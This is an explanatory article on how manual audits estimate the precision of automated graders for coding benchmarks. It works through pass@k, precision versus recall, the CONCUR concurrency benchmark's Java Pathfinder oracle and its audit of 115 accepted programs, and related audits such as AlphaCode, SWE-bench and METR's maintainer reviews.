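# Estimating the precision of an automated program grader by manual audit

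## Automated oracles, accepted programs and precision

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that researchers use to measure how well language models write software. Each task describes what a program should do, the model writes the program, and other software, called the automated oracle, accepts or rejects it. No person reads the code, which would be impractical with hundreds of tasks, dozens of models and several attempts at each task. The benchmark's score is the number of programs the oracle accepts.

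Oracles sometimes accept incorrect programs, and researchers can use a manual audit to estimate how often. They draw a sample of the accepted programs, and two or more people review each one. The share that the reviewers confirm as correct is an estimate of the oracle's precision.

### From verdicts to a pass rate

The practice took its familiar form with HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems introduced alongside the Codex model in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). Until then, most researchers had scored generated code by how closely its text matched a reference solution. Chen and colleagues objected that a task has a huge number of correct solutions, many of which look little like the reference, so they ran the code instead. They counted a program as correct if it passed the problem's unit tests, which are small checks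 that run the program on a chosen input and compare the output with the expected one. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem.

With one attempt per task, the pass rate is just the number of accepted programs divided by the number of tasks. But models give different answers on different attempts, so Chen and colleagues also wanted the chance that at least one of k attempts passes, which they call pass@k. They generate n programs for a task (200 in their experiments), count the c programs that pass, and compute

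pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs picked at random from the n all fail. If 10 attempts at a task give 3 passes, pass@1 is 30% and pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or about 71%. The score for the whole benchmark is the average over its tasks. Note that c is the number of programs that the oracle accepted, whether or not they are right.

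Tests are only one kind of oracle. *CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) sets models 115 problems in concurrent Java, where several threads run at once and a bug may appear only under one particular timing. An ordinary test run covers a single timing, so *CONCUR* uses a model checker, Java Pathfinder, which works through the possible orderings of the threads up to a set limit and reports deadlocks, data races, uncaught exceptions and similar errors. A program counts as correct if it compiles and the checker reports nothing. By that rule, GPT-5 had 89 of 115 programs accepted at the first attempt (77.39%).

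### Why a program can pass and still be wrong

A year is a leap year if it divides by 4, except that a year dividing by 100 is not a leap year unless it also divides by 400. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, use this rule to explain what an oracle does, and it also makes a compact example of a bad acceptance. Suppose a model writes:

```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
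```

The benchmark has two tests, one expecting true for 2024 and one expecting false for 2023. The function passes both, but it also returns true for 1900, which was not a leap year.

Researchers who work on automatic bug repair call a patch (a set of changes to existing code) "plausible" if a particular test suite accepts it. Correctness is a stronger requirement, since the patched program must behave as intended everywhere it will operate. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) attribute the gap between plausibility and correctness partly to sampling, because a finite set of tests covers only some of the behaviour that matters.

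*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) describes an extended HumanEval with many automatically generated inputs, which exposed a significant amount of wrong code that the original tests had missed. More inputs don't help, though, if the check is too weak to detect the error. Mughal and Bilal mention a looser check, an assertion that any year reported as a leap year must be divisible by 4. The faulty function above satisfies that assertion for every year, so no number of inputs would reveal the fault. The model checker in *CONCUR* has a similar limitation. It can explore many thread orderings, but none of its error categories covers a program that runs smoothly and computes the wrong value.

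Oracles also reject correct programs. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, examined SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks from real software projects in which a model must fix a reported bug and hidden tests decide whether it succeeded. They found both kinds of mistake. In one task, a wrong patch to pandas, a data-analysis library, passed every test despite ignoring an argument it was supposed to handle. In another, the test relied on a private method and a private flag not mentioned in the bug report, so a correct fix written from the report would fail. Of the 2,001 tasks whose tests they judged, 55% had a test that rejects correct fixes.

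### Precision and recall

Suppose that models generate 1,000 programs for a benchmark. 400 of them are in fact correct, and the oracle accepts 300. The oracle's verdict and the truth together give four kinds of program:

| | Correct | Faulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 240 | 60 (false accepts) | 300 |
| Rejected | 160 (false rejects) | 540 | 700 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

A false accept is an accepted program that is in fact faulty, like the leap-year function. A false reject is a rejected program that is in fact correct, like the good fix that fails because of a private flag. Two measures of the oracle come out of the table, and He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, define them for test suites in just this way:

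- Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct: 240 / 300 = 80%.
- Recall is the share of all correct programs that the oracle accepts: 240 / 400 = 60%.

Precision is calculated from the top row and recall from the left-hand column. They can vary independently. An oracle that accepted every program would have a recall of 100% but, with these programs, a precision of only 40%. The pass rate is a third measure. Here it is 30%, lower than the 40% of programs that are correct, because this oracle wrongly rejects more programs than it wrongly accepts.

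Running the oracle produces the row totals. The column totals are harder to get, because somebody has to establish which programs are really correct. He and colleagues could fill in all four cells because their tasks came from programming contests, so they could get verdicts from the contests' official tests or judging sites. Most benchmarks have no more reliable source of verdicts than the oracle itself, so people have to read the code.

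### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

Papers on this subject often report a "false positive rate", a term used for two different fractions. Both have the number of false accepts as the numerator, but the denominator can be either the number of accepted programs or the number of faulty programs. In the table, the 60 false accepts are 20% of the 300 accepted programs but 10% of the 600 faulty programs.

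Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, mean the share of accepted programs that are faulty. For each dataset they picked 50 problems that their model had solved according to the tests, and read one solution to each. The faulty share was 60% for a dataset called APPS and 30% for HumanEval. For their own dataset, CodeContests, it was 62% at first and 4% after they had generated extra tests and dropped problems with too few. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) uses the phrase in the same sense. Of 216 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, the official judge of the LeetCode site rejected 4, which gives a false positive rate of 1.85%. (Confusingly, that benchmark also has a score called "precision", which concerns how much of a model's edit the repair actually needed and has nothing to do with the oracle.)

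Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, start from the same CodeContests data but define the rate as "the fraction of incorrect solutions that pass all tests". They measured it on human submissions labelled "incorrect". Over 257 problems, the average was 8.27% with the original tests and 2.11% after they added new ones. The 8.27% does not conflict with the 4% from Li and colleagues, because the two rates have different denominators and come from different programs. Converting one kind of rate into the other requires knowing what fraction of the programs were faulty to begin with and what fraction of the correct ones the oracle accepts.

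*CodeContests+* (2025) and *AetherCode* (2025) avoid the phrase and instead report a true positive rate, or recall, and a true negative rate, which is the share of faulty programs that the tests reject. In the table the true negative rate is 540 / 600, or 90%, which a reader could easily mistake for the precision, which is 80%. *CodeContests+* sampled 100 correct and 100 faulty submissions for each problem. This is a sensible way to measure the two rates, but it fixes the mix of correct and faulty programs, so a precision calculated from the same sample would be a poor guide to the precision on programs that an actual model writes.

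In software testing more broadly, "false positive" can mean the reverse. *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026) uses it for a passed test reported as failed, which makes sense if a "positive" is an alarm. The benchmark literature would call that a false negative. "False accept" and "false reject" are safer terms because they describe what the oracle did.

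### What an audit measures

An audit of accepted programs measures precision. Subtracting the precision from 100% gives the share of accepted programs that are faulty, which Li and colleagues call the false positive rate. The audit cannot measure either recall or the share of faulty programs that the grader accepts, because the sample includes no rejected programs.

He and colleagues ran programs written by OpenAI's GPT-4o against several test suites. The tests from the existing TACO dataset had an average precision of about 88% and a recall of about 75%. A suite whose inputs a language model had written directly had a precision of about 81% and a recall of about 98%. Somebody who audited only the accepted programs would prefer the TACO tests and would not learn that they reject about a quarter of the correct programs. The precision of a test suite also changes with the model that wrote the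 programs.

### The steps of an audit

Audits differ a lot in their details, but the work falls into seven steps, each of which depends on the ones before it.

1. Fix the standard. Before anyone reads code, the researchers write down what "correct" means. They have to decide, for example, whether reviewers should judge a program against the task description or against a reference solution, and what to do with a program that gives the right answers too slowly.

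2. Define the frame. The sampling frame is the full list of programs from which the sample will come, and the result applies only to that list. For the 1,000 programs above, it would be the 300 accepted ones. The LeetCode check in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* had a narrower frame, because it covered only accepted patches that differed from the reference solution. Its 1.85% is therefore probably somewhat higher than the rate among all accepted patches.

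3. Draw the sample. Chance should decide which programs go in, so that nobody can pick the easy or the interesting ones. An audit might take 50 of the 300.

4. Review independently. At least two reviewers judge each program, and neither sees the other's verdict before giving their own. Withholding information of this kind is called blinding.

5. Reconcile. Where the reviewers disagree, they talk it through or hand the case to a third person, which is adjudication. Some cases may stay open, and the researchers have to say how they count them. The effect can be large. When Zhang and colleagues checked 1,854 distinct passing patches (with two AI systems as judges and executed counterexamples as proof of error), 26.1% turned out wrong and another 37.3% stayed undetermined. Depending on how one counts the undetermined patches, the precision is anywhere from about 37% to about 74%.

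6. Estimate. If the reviewers confirm 40 of the 50 programs, the estimated precision is 80%. Huang and colleagues, who confirmed 106 of 115, report 92% in the same way. The estimate needs a margin of error, since another draw of 50 from the same 300 programs might easily have given 37 or 43.

7. Interpret. The researchers work out what the figure supports, given all the choices above. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* includes a small audit in which expert reviewers read 100 accepted patches and found no errors. That is good evidence that false accepts are rare there, but it does not show that there are none. An oracle with a precision of 98% would produce a clean sample of 100 about 13% of the time, and the LeetCode judge did find 4 faulty patches among its 216.

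## An audit from start to finish: 115 concurrent Java programs

Huang and colleagues published the CONCUR benchmark in March 2026, along with an audit of its oracle. They gave 115 problems to 23 language models, and the oracle accepted 829 of the 2,645 first attempts. Two reviewers read 115 of those 829 programs and confirmed 106, which gives a precision of 92%.

### The problems

CONCUR starts from 43 problems in *Java Concurrency in Practice*, a standard textbook. Huang and colleagues left out anything that needed outside libraries, a database or a user interface. They then had Google's Gemini model write three variations on each problem, checked these by hand and kept 72, which cover 24 of the original problems. So 96 of the 115 problems are either one of those 24 originals or a variation on one.

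The prompt specifies a complete Java 8 program in a single file, with a small, fixed number of threads and loop iterations. The program must also have a main method, where a Java program starts running. This matters a lot for the audit because CONCUR, unlike HumanEval, has no tests that call the model's code, so the model writes both the classes the task requires and the main method that uses them.

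The textbook prints only fragments of most solutions, so two of the authors wrote a full reference solution to each problem. They each listed what the program had to do, merged their lists through discussion and took disagreements to a third author. The reference solutions later set the limits of the oracle's search, and the reviewers compare the models' programs with them.

### How the model checker decides

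Suppose a counter starts at 0 and two threads, A and B, each add 1 to it. To add 1, a thread reads the current value and then writes back the new one. If A finishes both steps before B starts, the counter ends at 2. If both threads read before either one writes, they both read 0 and write 1, so one of the additions is lost. The four steps can happen in six orders, and four of the six give the wrong total. Ordinary test runs could easily go through only the two harmless orders.

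Java Pathfinder, which started at NASA in 1999, works through the orders in which threads can run by running the program inside its own virtual machine, which can save the program's complete state and restore it later. Artho, Pařízek and colleagues explain in *JPF* that whenever more than one thread could run next, the tool picks one and carries on, then backtracks to the same point and tries the others. In the counter program it would report a data race, in which several threads access the same memory without synchronization and at least one writes to it. It also produces a trace of the steps that led to the error.

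The search is difficult because the threads' steps can run in so many orders. Four threads with two steps each already have 2,520 possible orders. Java Pathfinder recognises states it has visited before and skips many orders that make no difference, but NASA Tech Briefs' *Model Checker for Java Programs* (2007) still recommends it mainly for programs under 10,000 lines. Huang and colleagues limit the search in two ways to keep it manageable. They allow a model's program ten times the search depth measured on the reference solution, and they set a time limit, which is nine seconds in their example configuration.

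Besides races, deadlocks and uncaught exceptions, the oracle rejects programs for starvation, where a thread never gets to run. It also rejects programs that fail to follow the prompt by having no main method or using only one thread. Huang and colleagues added the single-thread check because models often wrote thread-safe code and then ran all of it in one thread. For example, one model built a vehicle tracker on a thread-safe map, but its main method only filled in two starting locations and stopped, which Java Pathfinder's standard checks don't flag as an error.

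Some of the rejections are debatable. A program fails if it gets a "termination error", which means that the checking broke down, even though CONCUR's website attributes these errors to Java Pathfinder or the computer rather than to the program. Huang and colleagues defend this on the grounds that the tool does finish on the reference solutions. They also print a sample deadlock report in which two threads from a thread pool are waiting for their next task. Idle pool threads wait like this until the program shuts the pool down, so the fault may be a missing shutdown call. An audit of accepted programs doesn't cover such cases.

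### Faults that need an assertion

Now suppose that a programmer tries to repair the counter with a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time, but takes the lock separately for each step:

```java
int value;
synchronized (lock) { value = counter; }
synchronized (lock) { counter = value + 1; }
```

Every access is now synchronized, so there is no data race. But A can still read 0 and release the lock, and B can read 0 before A writes. The total is wrong in the same four orders as before. Java Pathfinder explores all four and reports no error, because no thread gets stuck, no exception occurs and nothing in the program identifies 2 as the right answer.

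An assertion, a line stating a condition that must hold, would supply that information. Here it could be `assert counter == 2;`, placed after both threads have finished. Java Pathfinder would reach a thread order that makes the condition false and report it, because a failed assertion counts as an uncaught exception, as Artho and Visser note in *Java Pathfinder at SV-COMP 2019 (competition contribution)*. The oracle could therefore detect this fault without any change to the tool. But the constraints listed in the prompt don't include assertions, so a program has one only if the model happened to write it.

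Some faults would go undetected even with assertions. Huang and colleagues say their set-up cannot detect livelock, in which threads keep reacting to one another without getting any work done. The search limits can also hide faults. When a path reaches the depth limit, Java Pathfinder drops it and moves on to the next, so it can finish without reporting an error even if a fault lay further along the dropped path.

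The tool also takes two shortcuts. It stores a compressed fingerprint of each state instead of the full state, and it groups instructions that it judges not to affect other threads. Artho and Visser acknowledge that both shortcuts can make it miss behaviours, so they call it a bug-finding tool rather than a verification tool. Artho and colleagues add that it misses very few violations in practice. For CONCUR's small programs, the lack of a stated right answer is probably a much bigger weakness than the shortcuts.

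### The sample

The sampling frame was the 829 programs accepted on the first attempt. Models contributed unevenly, with 89 programs from GPT-5 and 3 from Mistral 7B. Huang and colleagues drew 115 programs, about one in seven, and describe the draw as random but also as covering every model.

Those two descriptions are not quite consistent. A simple random sample of 115 programs would miss all three Mistral programs about 64% of the time, and several other models had only a few accepted programs. Some rule almost certainly guaranteed that each model was represented, but Huang and colleagues don't say what it was. Such a rule gives programs unequal inclusion probabilities, which the estimate should account for.

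They also write in their summary of the results that the sample covers all models and all *problems*, but in their longer account of the protocol that it covers all models and all problem *categories*. With 115 programs and 115 problems, covering every problem means taking exactly one program for each. The only accepted program for a problem would then be certain to enter the sample, while each of twenty accepted programs for an easier problem would have a 5% chance. Covering every category is a much looser requirement, and it's hard to know what it involved because Huang and colleagues never list the categories.

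### Three stages of review

The reviewers were two of the authors. According to the longer account, each of them took every sampled program through three stages.

1. Structural match. The reviewer compares the program with the reference solution and checks that it has the classes, methods and shared data that the prompt asks for. Different names and a different internal arrangement are acceptable.

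2. Interaction between threads. The reviewer reads the main method to see whether it creates several threads, whether their operations overlap and whether they work on the same objects. A program in which the threads never affect one another fails here.

3. Checklist. The reviewer turns the prompt into a list of requirements, such as the number of threads, the synchronization mechanism and the pattern of interaction. (One common pattern is producer–consumer, where some threads add items to a queue and others remove them.) A program that misses any item is incorrect, even if it runs without errors.

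The third stage depends heavily on what the reviewer puts on the list. The counter with two separate locks would pass the first two stages because it has the right parts and its threads share an object. It would also satisfy an item such as "uses a lock". The reviewer would find the fault only if the list included an item about the final total, or if they worked through the possible orders of execution.

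When the two reviewers disagreed about a program, they discussed it, and they consulted a third author if they still could not agree. Huang and colleagues mention comparing the programs' "outputs" with the reference solution, but they don't say whether the reviewers ran the programs or worked out the outputs by reading the code.

### The nine faulty programs

The reviewers found nine false accepts, of four types:

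| Fault | Programs | Why the oracle reported nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong values passed between threads | 4 | The program runs smoothly and computes the wrong result |
| Threads that end too early or improperly | 2 | Ending early is neither a deadlock nor an exception |
| No interaction between threads | 2 | Threads that share nothing cannot race or block one another |
| Incomplete class definition | 1 | Java compiles a class that lacks a required method if nothing needs that method |

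Wrong values are the largest group. Huang and colleagues describe programs that update the wrong shared variable or give a thread the wrong argument. The synchronization in these programs can be correct but protect the wrong data. The thread-ending faults include main methods that start worker threads and continue without waiting for them, so the program may use a result before it is ready.

Huang and colleagues print one example in which the threads don't interact. The task, called ServerStatusBeforeSplit, requires several threads to coordinate through a shared object. Simplified, the model's main method does this:

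```java
ExecutorService pool = Executors.newFixedThreadPool(2);
pool.submit(() -> { var a = new ServerStatusBeforeSplit(); });
pool.submit(() -> { var b = new ServerStatusBeforeSplit(); });
pool.shutdown();
```

The first line creates a pool of two threads. The next two lines each submit a task to the pool that creates its own ServerStatusBeforeSplit object. Object `a` exists only inside the first task and `b` only inside the second, so neither thread can reach the other's object. Then the pool shuts down and the program ends.

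Java Pathfinder can try every order of these steps without finding a problem. There is no data race because the threads share no object, and there is no deadlock because neither thread waits for the other. The program also passes the thread count, which checks only that more than one thread exists, not whether they interact. A reviewer who reads the main method rejects the program at the second stage. To meet the requirement, the model should have created one object before the two tasks and used it in both.

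This fault also disables the rest of the check. If the model had omitted all the locking inside the ServerStatusBeforeSplit class, the oracle would still have accepted the program, because a missing lock causes a race only when two threads use the same object. Java Pathfinder tests the class only in the ways the main method uses it, and the model wrote the main method, so a model that writes undemanding main methods is tested less thoroughly.

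Huang and colleagues call the lack of interaction between threads "prevalent" among the false accepts, but they count only two such cases among the nine, and four with wrong values. They suggest adding assertions automatically or checking programs against a specification. Assertions could catch many of the wrong values, just as one would catch the lost addition in the counter. They would help less when threads never interact, because the check would have to establish that two threads used the same object.

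None of the nine faults is a race or deadlock that Java Pathfinder missed. This is mildly reassuring about the search limits, but the reviewers could easily have missed such a fault too. Their three stages cover structure, interaction and the requirements in the prompt, and none includes a search for a harmful order of steps. People are also bad at that kind of search, which is a large part of why model checkers are used. Huang and colleagues describe concurrency bugs as hard to find even for experienced developers. The audit is a fairly good test of whether accepted programs do what the prompt asked, but it relies largely on Java Pathfinder to determine whether they are free of timing bugs. If some of the 106 confirmed programs contain such bugs, the true precision is lower than 92%.

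### Gaps in the published account

The two descriptions of the audit also differ on what the reviewers did independently. In the longer description, both authors reviewed each program independently and then resolved their disagreements. In the summary, they independently wrote a checklist for each program, then "merged their assessments through discussion".

According to the longer description, there were 230 separate verdicts, two for each program, so anyone with the records could count how often the two differed. The summary could also mean that the authors agreed on what to check and then judged each program together. That would make them less likely to forget a requirement, but it would not provide two independent opinions on whether the program met it. If one reviewer misread a program and explained that reading confidently, the other might go along. The descriptions could both be true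 if the authors wrote separate checklists, reached separate verdicts and then discussed both. Huang and colleagues don't make clear which procedure they used.

They don't report the number of disagreements either, how many cases went to the third author, or any statistic of agreement between the reviewers. A reader can't tell whether the two authors agreed on nearly every program or disagreed about thirty of them, which would affect how to interpret the total of 106.

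Huang and colleagues don't mention any blinding. The reviewers must have known that the oracle had accepted every program, because only accepted programs entered the sample. But somebody could have removed the models' names, so that a reviewer did not know whether the code came from GPT-5 or a much weaker model.

Huang and colleagues give no confidence interval for the 92%, and their discussion of limitations mislabels the same result as a "recall" of 92.2%. They also don't break the result down by model. Nine faults across 23 models would be too few to estimate each model's precision, but a list would show whether the faults came mostly from the weaker models or also from those at the top of the ranking. The researchers have released the problems, prompts and configuration files, but do not mention releasing the reviewers' checklists or verdicts.

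## Four views of what an audit is for

The CONCUR audit lacked a confidence interval and blinding. These omissions are serious if Huang and colleagues wanted to measure how often Java Pathfinder's acceptances are right, but if they wanted to find out what it misses, the audit largely succeeded.

Researchers audit coding benchmarks with at least four aims: to check the oracle for serious weaknesses, to measure its precision as in a survey, to prove that particular programs are faulty, and to find out whether anyone would use the code. Several studies combine two or more of these. Few researchers defend their aim at length, and it mostly shows in how they design the audit and which limits they admit.

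### A check on the oracle

Huang and colleagues write that they audited CONCUR to "assess the reliability of our automated oracle and to characterize its limitations". The AlphaCode audit, which covered 50 programs per dataset, had a similar aim. Both teams read a modest number of programs and looked at what had gone wrong.

The argument for keeping an audit small is that reading programs takes a long time and reviewers learn the most from the first few dozen. Two reviews of every accepted CONCUR program would have meant 1,658 readings, instead of 230 for the sample of 115. A type of fault that affects 2% of accepted programs has about a 90% chance of appearing at least once in a random sample of that size, and the reviewers then only have to recognise it. A bad result can also be useful even with a wide margin of error. When the AlphaCode researchers found a faulty share of 62% in the first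 version of their dataset, the true share could have been from about 48% to 74%, but the tests needed work in either case.

*SciCodePile* (2026), a benchmark of scientific programming, is unusually explicit that practical limits affected the size of its audit. Two reviewers who knew both computational science and software engineering examined 40 of its 200 tasks, a ratio that "balances coverage with feasibility". They audited the test suites, not accepted programs, and found that 34 of the 40 suites matched the task description and accepted the reference solution without trouble. The team then made small repairs to a few tasks in the benchmark, such as adding a missing import.

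A good check needs written criteria, reviewers who understand the tasks, and an actionable description of the faults, but it doesn't need to settle the exact error rate. Huang and colleagues concede that their oracle still misses functional faults, and in their discussion of limitations they conclude only that the approach "can be reliable".

Elsewhere, though, they say that the audit serves "to estimate precision", and they put the 92% in their introduction. Readers will compare it with the figures for other benchmarks, and a quick check may not be precise enough to support that comparison.

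### A survey of the accepted programs

Huang and colleagues read 115 programs, but the 92% is meant to describe all 829. A sample can support a claim about unread programs only if the researchers know how each program in the sample was selected.

Suppose a strong model wrote 200 of 300 accepted programs and a weak model wrote the other 100. Reviewers read 25 from each and confirm 24 of the strong model's programs and 15 of the weak model's. The raw share is 39 out of 50, or 78%. But each program from the strong model had a 1 in 8 chance of entering the sample, so it represents eight programs, while each one from the weak model represents four. The proper estimate, which requires knowing these inclusion probabilities, is (24 × 8 + 15 × 4) / 300, or 84%.

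Li, Song and colleagues (2026) apply this approach in *KernelAudit* to oracles for GPU kernels, which are small programs that run calculations on graphics chips. They drew a stratified random sample with known inclusion probabilities, hid the oracles' verdicts from the reviewers and calculated 95% intervals. Their audit is a good model of this approach, though they don't argue that every audit should follow it.

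Another safeguard is to make the important choices before seeing any results. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) describes an audit of 610 outputs whose numerical answers had matched the reference. The researchers used separate sampling frames to estimate different quantities. For example, to compare two experimental conditions, they drew 170 pairs from the 2,106 combinations of task and model that the oracle had accepted under both. They fixed the random seeds before anyone judged an output, so nobody could redraw an inconvenient sample. They also defined a false accept in advance, with an exception for programs that reach the intended result by an equivalent route. Five automated checks help pick out suspicious outputs but "never decide validity".

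Good sampling doesn't correct for reviewers' errors, however. Li, Song and colleagues point out that their intervals take the final human labels as given, so the intervals don't account for reviewers' mistakes or for differences in how people interpret a task's rules. This is a large omission, since their two reviewers disagreed on 29 of 120 records. Li, Song and colleagues also don't extend their results to other code generators or other kinds of GPU.

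Their study is only partly a survey. Most of its verdicts come from running the kernels under stress tests, execution traces and timing checks, and human reviewers check those verdicts.

### Proof by a failing input

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a model must resolve a reported issue in a real Python project, and its solution must pass tests. In one issue, SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, rejected ordinary points with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted" when a user switched off automatic evaluation. The coding tool CodeStory stopped the error by skipping the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off, and its patch passed the tests.

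Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, use this patch to show why reading is hard. A reviewer who compares it with the developers' own fix must look up how two other functions behave before they can tell that skipping the check is a mistake. A single line of code makes the same point:

```python
Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)
```

`I` is the imaginary unit, so SymPy should reject this point. It does so with the developers' fix but not with CodeStory's patch.

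Wang and colleagues call manual inspection "labor-intensive, error-prone" and say the effort is not reusable. A slightly different patch for the same issue needs a new review, whereas a test added to the test suite can catch the same mistake again. Anyone can also rerun a test, but to check a reviewer's verdict they have to read the code again.

Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, require particularly strict proof. They looked for faulty programs that the contest site AtCoder had accepted, and they recorded one only if it failed on an input that the problem statement allows. The expected output had to come from independently written solutions. They criticize earlier audits of contest tests for not certifying each reported fault, but they don't object to human reading itself.

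The ideal result is a list of failures that anyone can reproduce. But such a list gives only an upper limit on precision, because failing to find a bad input does not prove that a program is correct. If a search turns up failing inputs for 45 of 300 accepted programs, the precision is at most 85% and may be much lower. Xie and colleagues therefore describe their count as a lower bound on the faulty programs in their sample, not a rate for the whole site. They need accepted solutions to establish the right output, and they acknowledge that they haven't extended the method to tasks without them. CONCUR would pose a further problem, because the program in which each thread creates its own object takes no input. Someone would have to write a test for it before the method could show a failure.

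In ordinary software projects, it's often unclear whether a difference in behaviour is a fault. Wang and colleagues manually examined 77 patches that behaved differently from the developers' fixes in at least one test. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. The tests showed that the behaviour differed, but someone still had to say what the program should do. Xie and colleagues also rely on human judgement, but as a final check. One author reviewed a weighted random sample of 203 findings and overturned none.

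### A decision by the people who would use the code

Open-source projects have maintainers, who decide which proposed changes to merge into the code. They may reject a patch even if it fixes the reported bug. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had its own staff judge whether AI-written changes were ready to merge without substantial extra work. They considered whether each change worked, as well as its tests, documentation, formatting and general quality. In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which maintainers made the decision. It reasoned that real projects don't judge changes by the tests in SWE-bench Verified, so people could be misled if they read a score of 60% on that benchmark as the share of real issues a model can resolve.

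Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, build a whole benchmark around the question "Would the maintainer actually merge this PR?" (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.) One of their tasks is to add a function called `LOG_WARNING` to a C++ project and use it for every warning. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote code like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line of the warning\n";
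std::cerr << "Second line of the warning\n";
```

Both lines currently go to the same place, so no input would reveal a problem. But if somebody later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its text, the second line will still go to the old place. Under the maintainer's criteria, this is a reason to reject the patch. An auditor who required a failing input would have to count the patch as correct.

The best reviewers for this purpose are the people who would normally make the decision, working much as they normally do. METR's maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, where such reviews usually take place, and METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change.

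Maintainers are not consistent judges, though. When METR showed them human-written changes that their projects had already merged, they approved only 68%. METR therefore measures the models against 68% instead of 100%. It also acknowledges that the maintainers lacked some of their usual automated checks, and that their standards may shift as AI writes more code. The models had no chance to respond to feedback, so METR does not present the rejections as a limit on what the models can do. It still regards benchmarks as one piece of evidence among several.

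METR borrows from survey practice by hiding the source of each change and reporting confidence intervals. Lu and colleagues combine approaches differently, having maintainers write the criteria and then using tests and a language model to apply them to each patch. They admit that this kind of grading is subjective and describe several rounds of manual quality control. The result is still another automated oracle, so its acceptances need an audit too. Lu and colleagues work for Cognition, which created the benchmark and is promoting it, and this is a reason to want somebody else to do that audit.

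### Where the views part

Six questions divide these approaches:

1. What counts as correct? The `LOG_WARNING` patch prints the right text, so whether it is a false accept depends on whether the standard covers only behaviour or also the quality of the code.

2. Which programs should the auditors draw, and how many? Fifty may be enough to expose a common weakness. Pinning down a precision of 92% to within three percentage points takes a random sample of about 300 from a large population.

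3. Who should review, and what may they know? A benchmark's authors understand its tasks best but have an interest in a good result. Maintainers know what their project needs, but they may recognise a change that they have already merged.

4. What should happen when reviewers disagree? A team that only wants to find weaknesses can talk the case through and move on. For a survey, the number of disagreements is itself evidence about how far to trust the labels.

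5. When does a verdict need a failing input? Reviewers can misread code, but some requirements are hard to turn into a test. AI auditors complicate the choice, since they can search for failing inputs on a scale that people can't.

6. What does the precision figure say about the benchmark's scores? A reassuring check may justify continuing to use the oracle. Correcting a model's pass rate takes a proper estimate, preferably for that model, and even a corrected score won't show how much of the code a maintainer would merge.

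## What the reviewer counts as correct

In 2022, the AlphaCode researchers read 50 programs that had passed the tests in their CodeContests dataset. Two gave wrong answers, so the precision of the tests was 96%. Another 21 gave right answers but were too slow for the contest's limits. If those count as faulty too, the precision drops to 54%.

Both calculations are right, because precision depends on how "correct" is defined. Auditors of coding benchmarks mostly use one of four standards: the program behaves like a reference solution, it satisfies a checklist drawn from the prompt, it complies with a written contract, or a maintainer would merge it.

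### The AlphaCode audit

For each dataset, Li and colleagues read solutions to 50 problems that a small version of their model had solved and looked for slow programs as well as wrong ones.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | n/a |
| CodeContests, before changes | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

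HumanEval has no figure in the last column because most of its problems set no time limit.

The improvement in CodeContests came from two changes. The researchers made new test inputs by slightly altering existing ones, such as changing an integer or swapping characters, and kept an input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output for it. They also dropped problems with fewer than five hidden or generated tests, and problems where every test had the same expected output, since a program that always printed "YES" could pass those. The 4% is better than it looks, because the model made up to a million attempts at each CodeContests problem but only 200 at each HumanEval problem. With more attempts, it is more likely that some wrong program will pass the tests.

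The changes did much less to catch slow programs, probably because the tests were too short. The contest site, Codeforces, doesn't show the full text of tests longer than about 400 characters, and slightly altering a short input produces another short input. One problem that Li and colleagues print allows strings of 100,000 characters. A program that compares every character with every other would need 10 billion comparisons for a string of that length, but only 160,000 for a string of 400.

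Li and colleagues quote the 4% in their introduction and treat "slow positives" as a separate category, which makes sense for studying whether a model can work out the right answer. But a contest would reject the slow programs, so 54% is the better estimate of how often an accepted program would have passed the real contest.

### Equivalence to a reference solution

Researchers in automatic bug repair usually have the developers' own fix, so they can compare each patch with it. *MultiMend* (2025) describes a typical standard, under which a patch is correct if it is identical to the developers' fix, matches a patch that the research community has already reviewed, or "achieves the same functionality and purpose".

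The last criterion leaves a lot to the reviewer's judgment. *On the Efficiency of Test Suite based Program Repair* (2020), a comparison of 16 repair tools for Java, tries to make it explicit with ten rules that would explain why earlier teams had labelled certain patches correct. For example, the rules allow a patch to throw the same exception with a different message, leave some unnecessary code in place, or add extra checks for missing values. The researchers accepted a patch only if it was identical to the developers' fix or fell under one of the rules. They knew the list was incomplete, so they avoided calling the other patches "incorrect".

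Without such rules, reviewers can reach opposite verdicts on the same code. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) describes a bug for which three repair tools produced the same patch. The tools' analysts disagreed about whether it was correct, and a panel of outside experts had judged it faulty. After an email discussion, the creators of two of the tools agreed that it was correct. They may well have been right, but they were judging their own tools' output.

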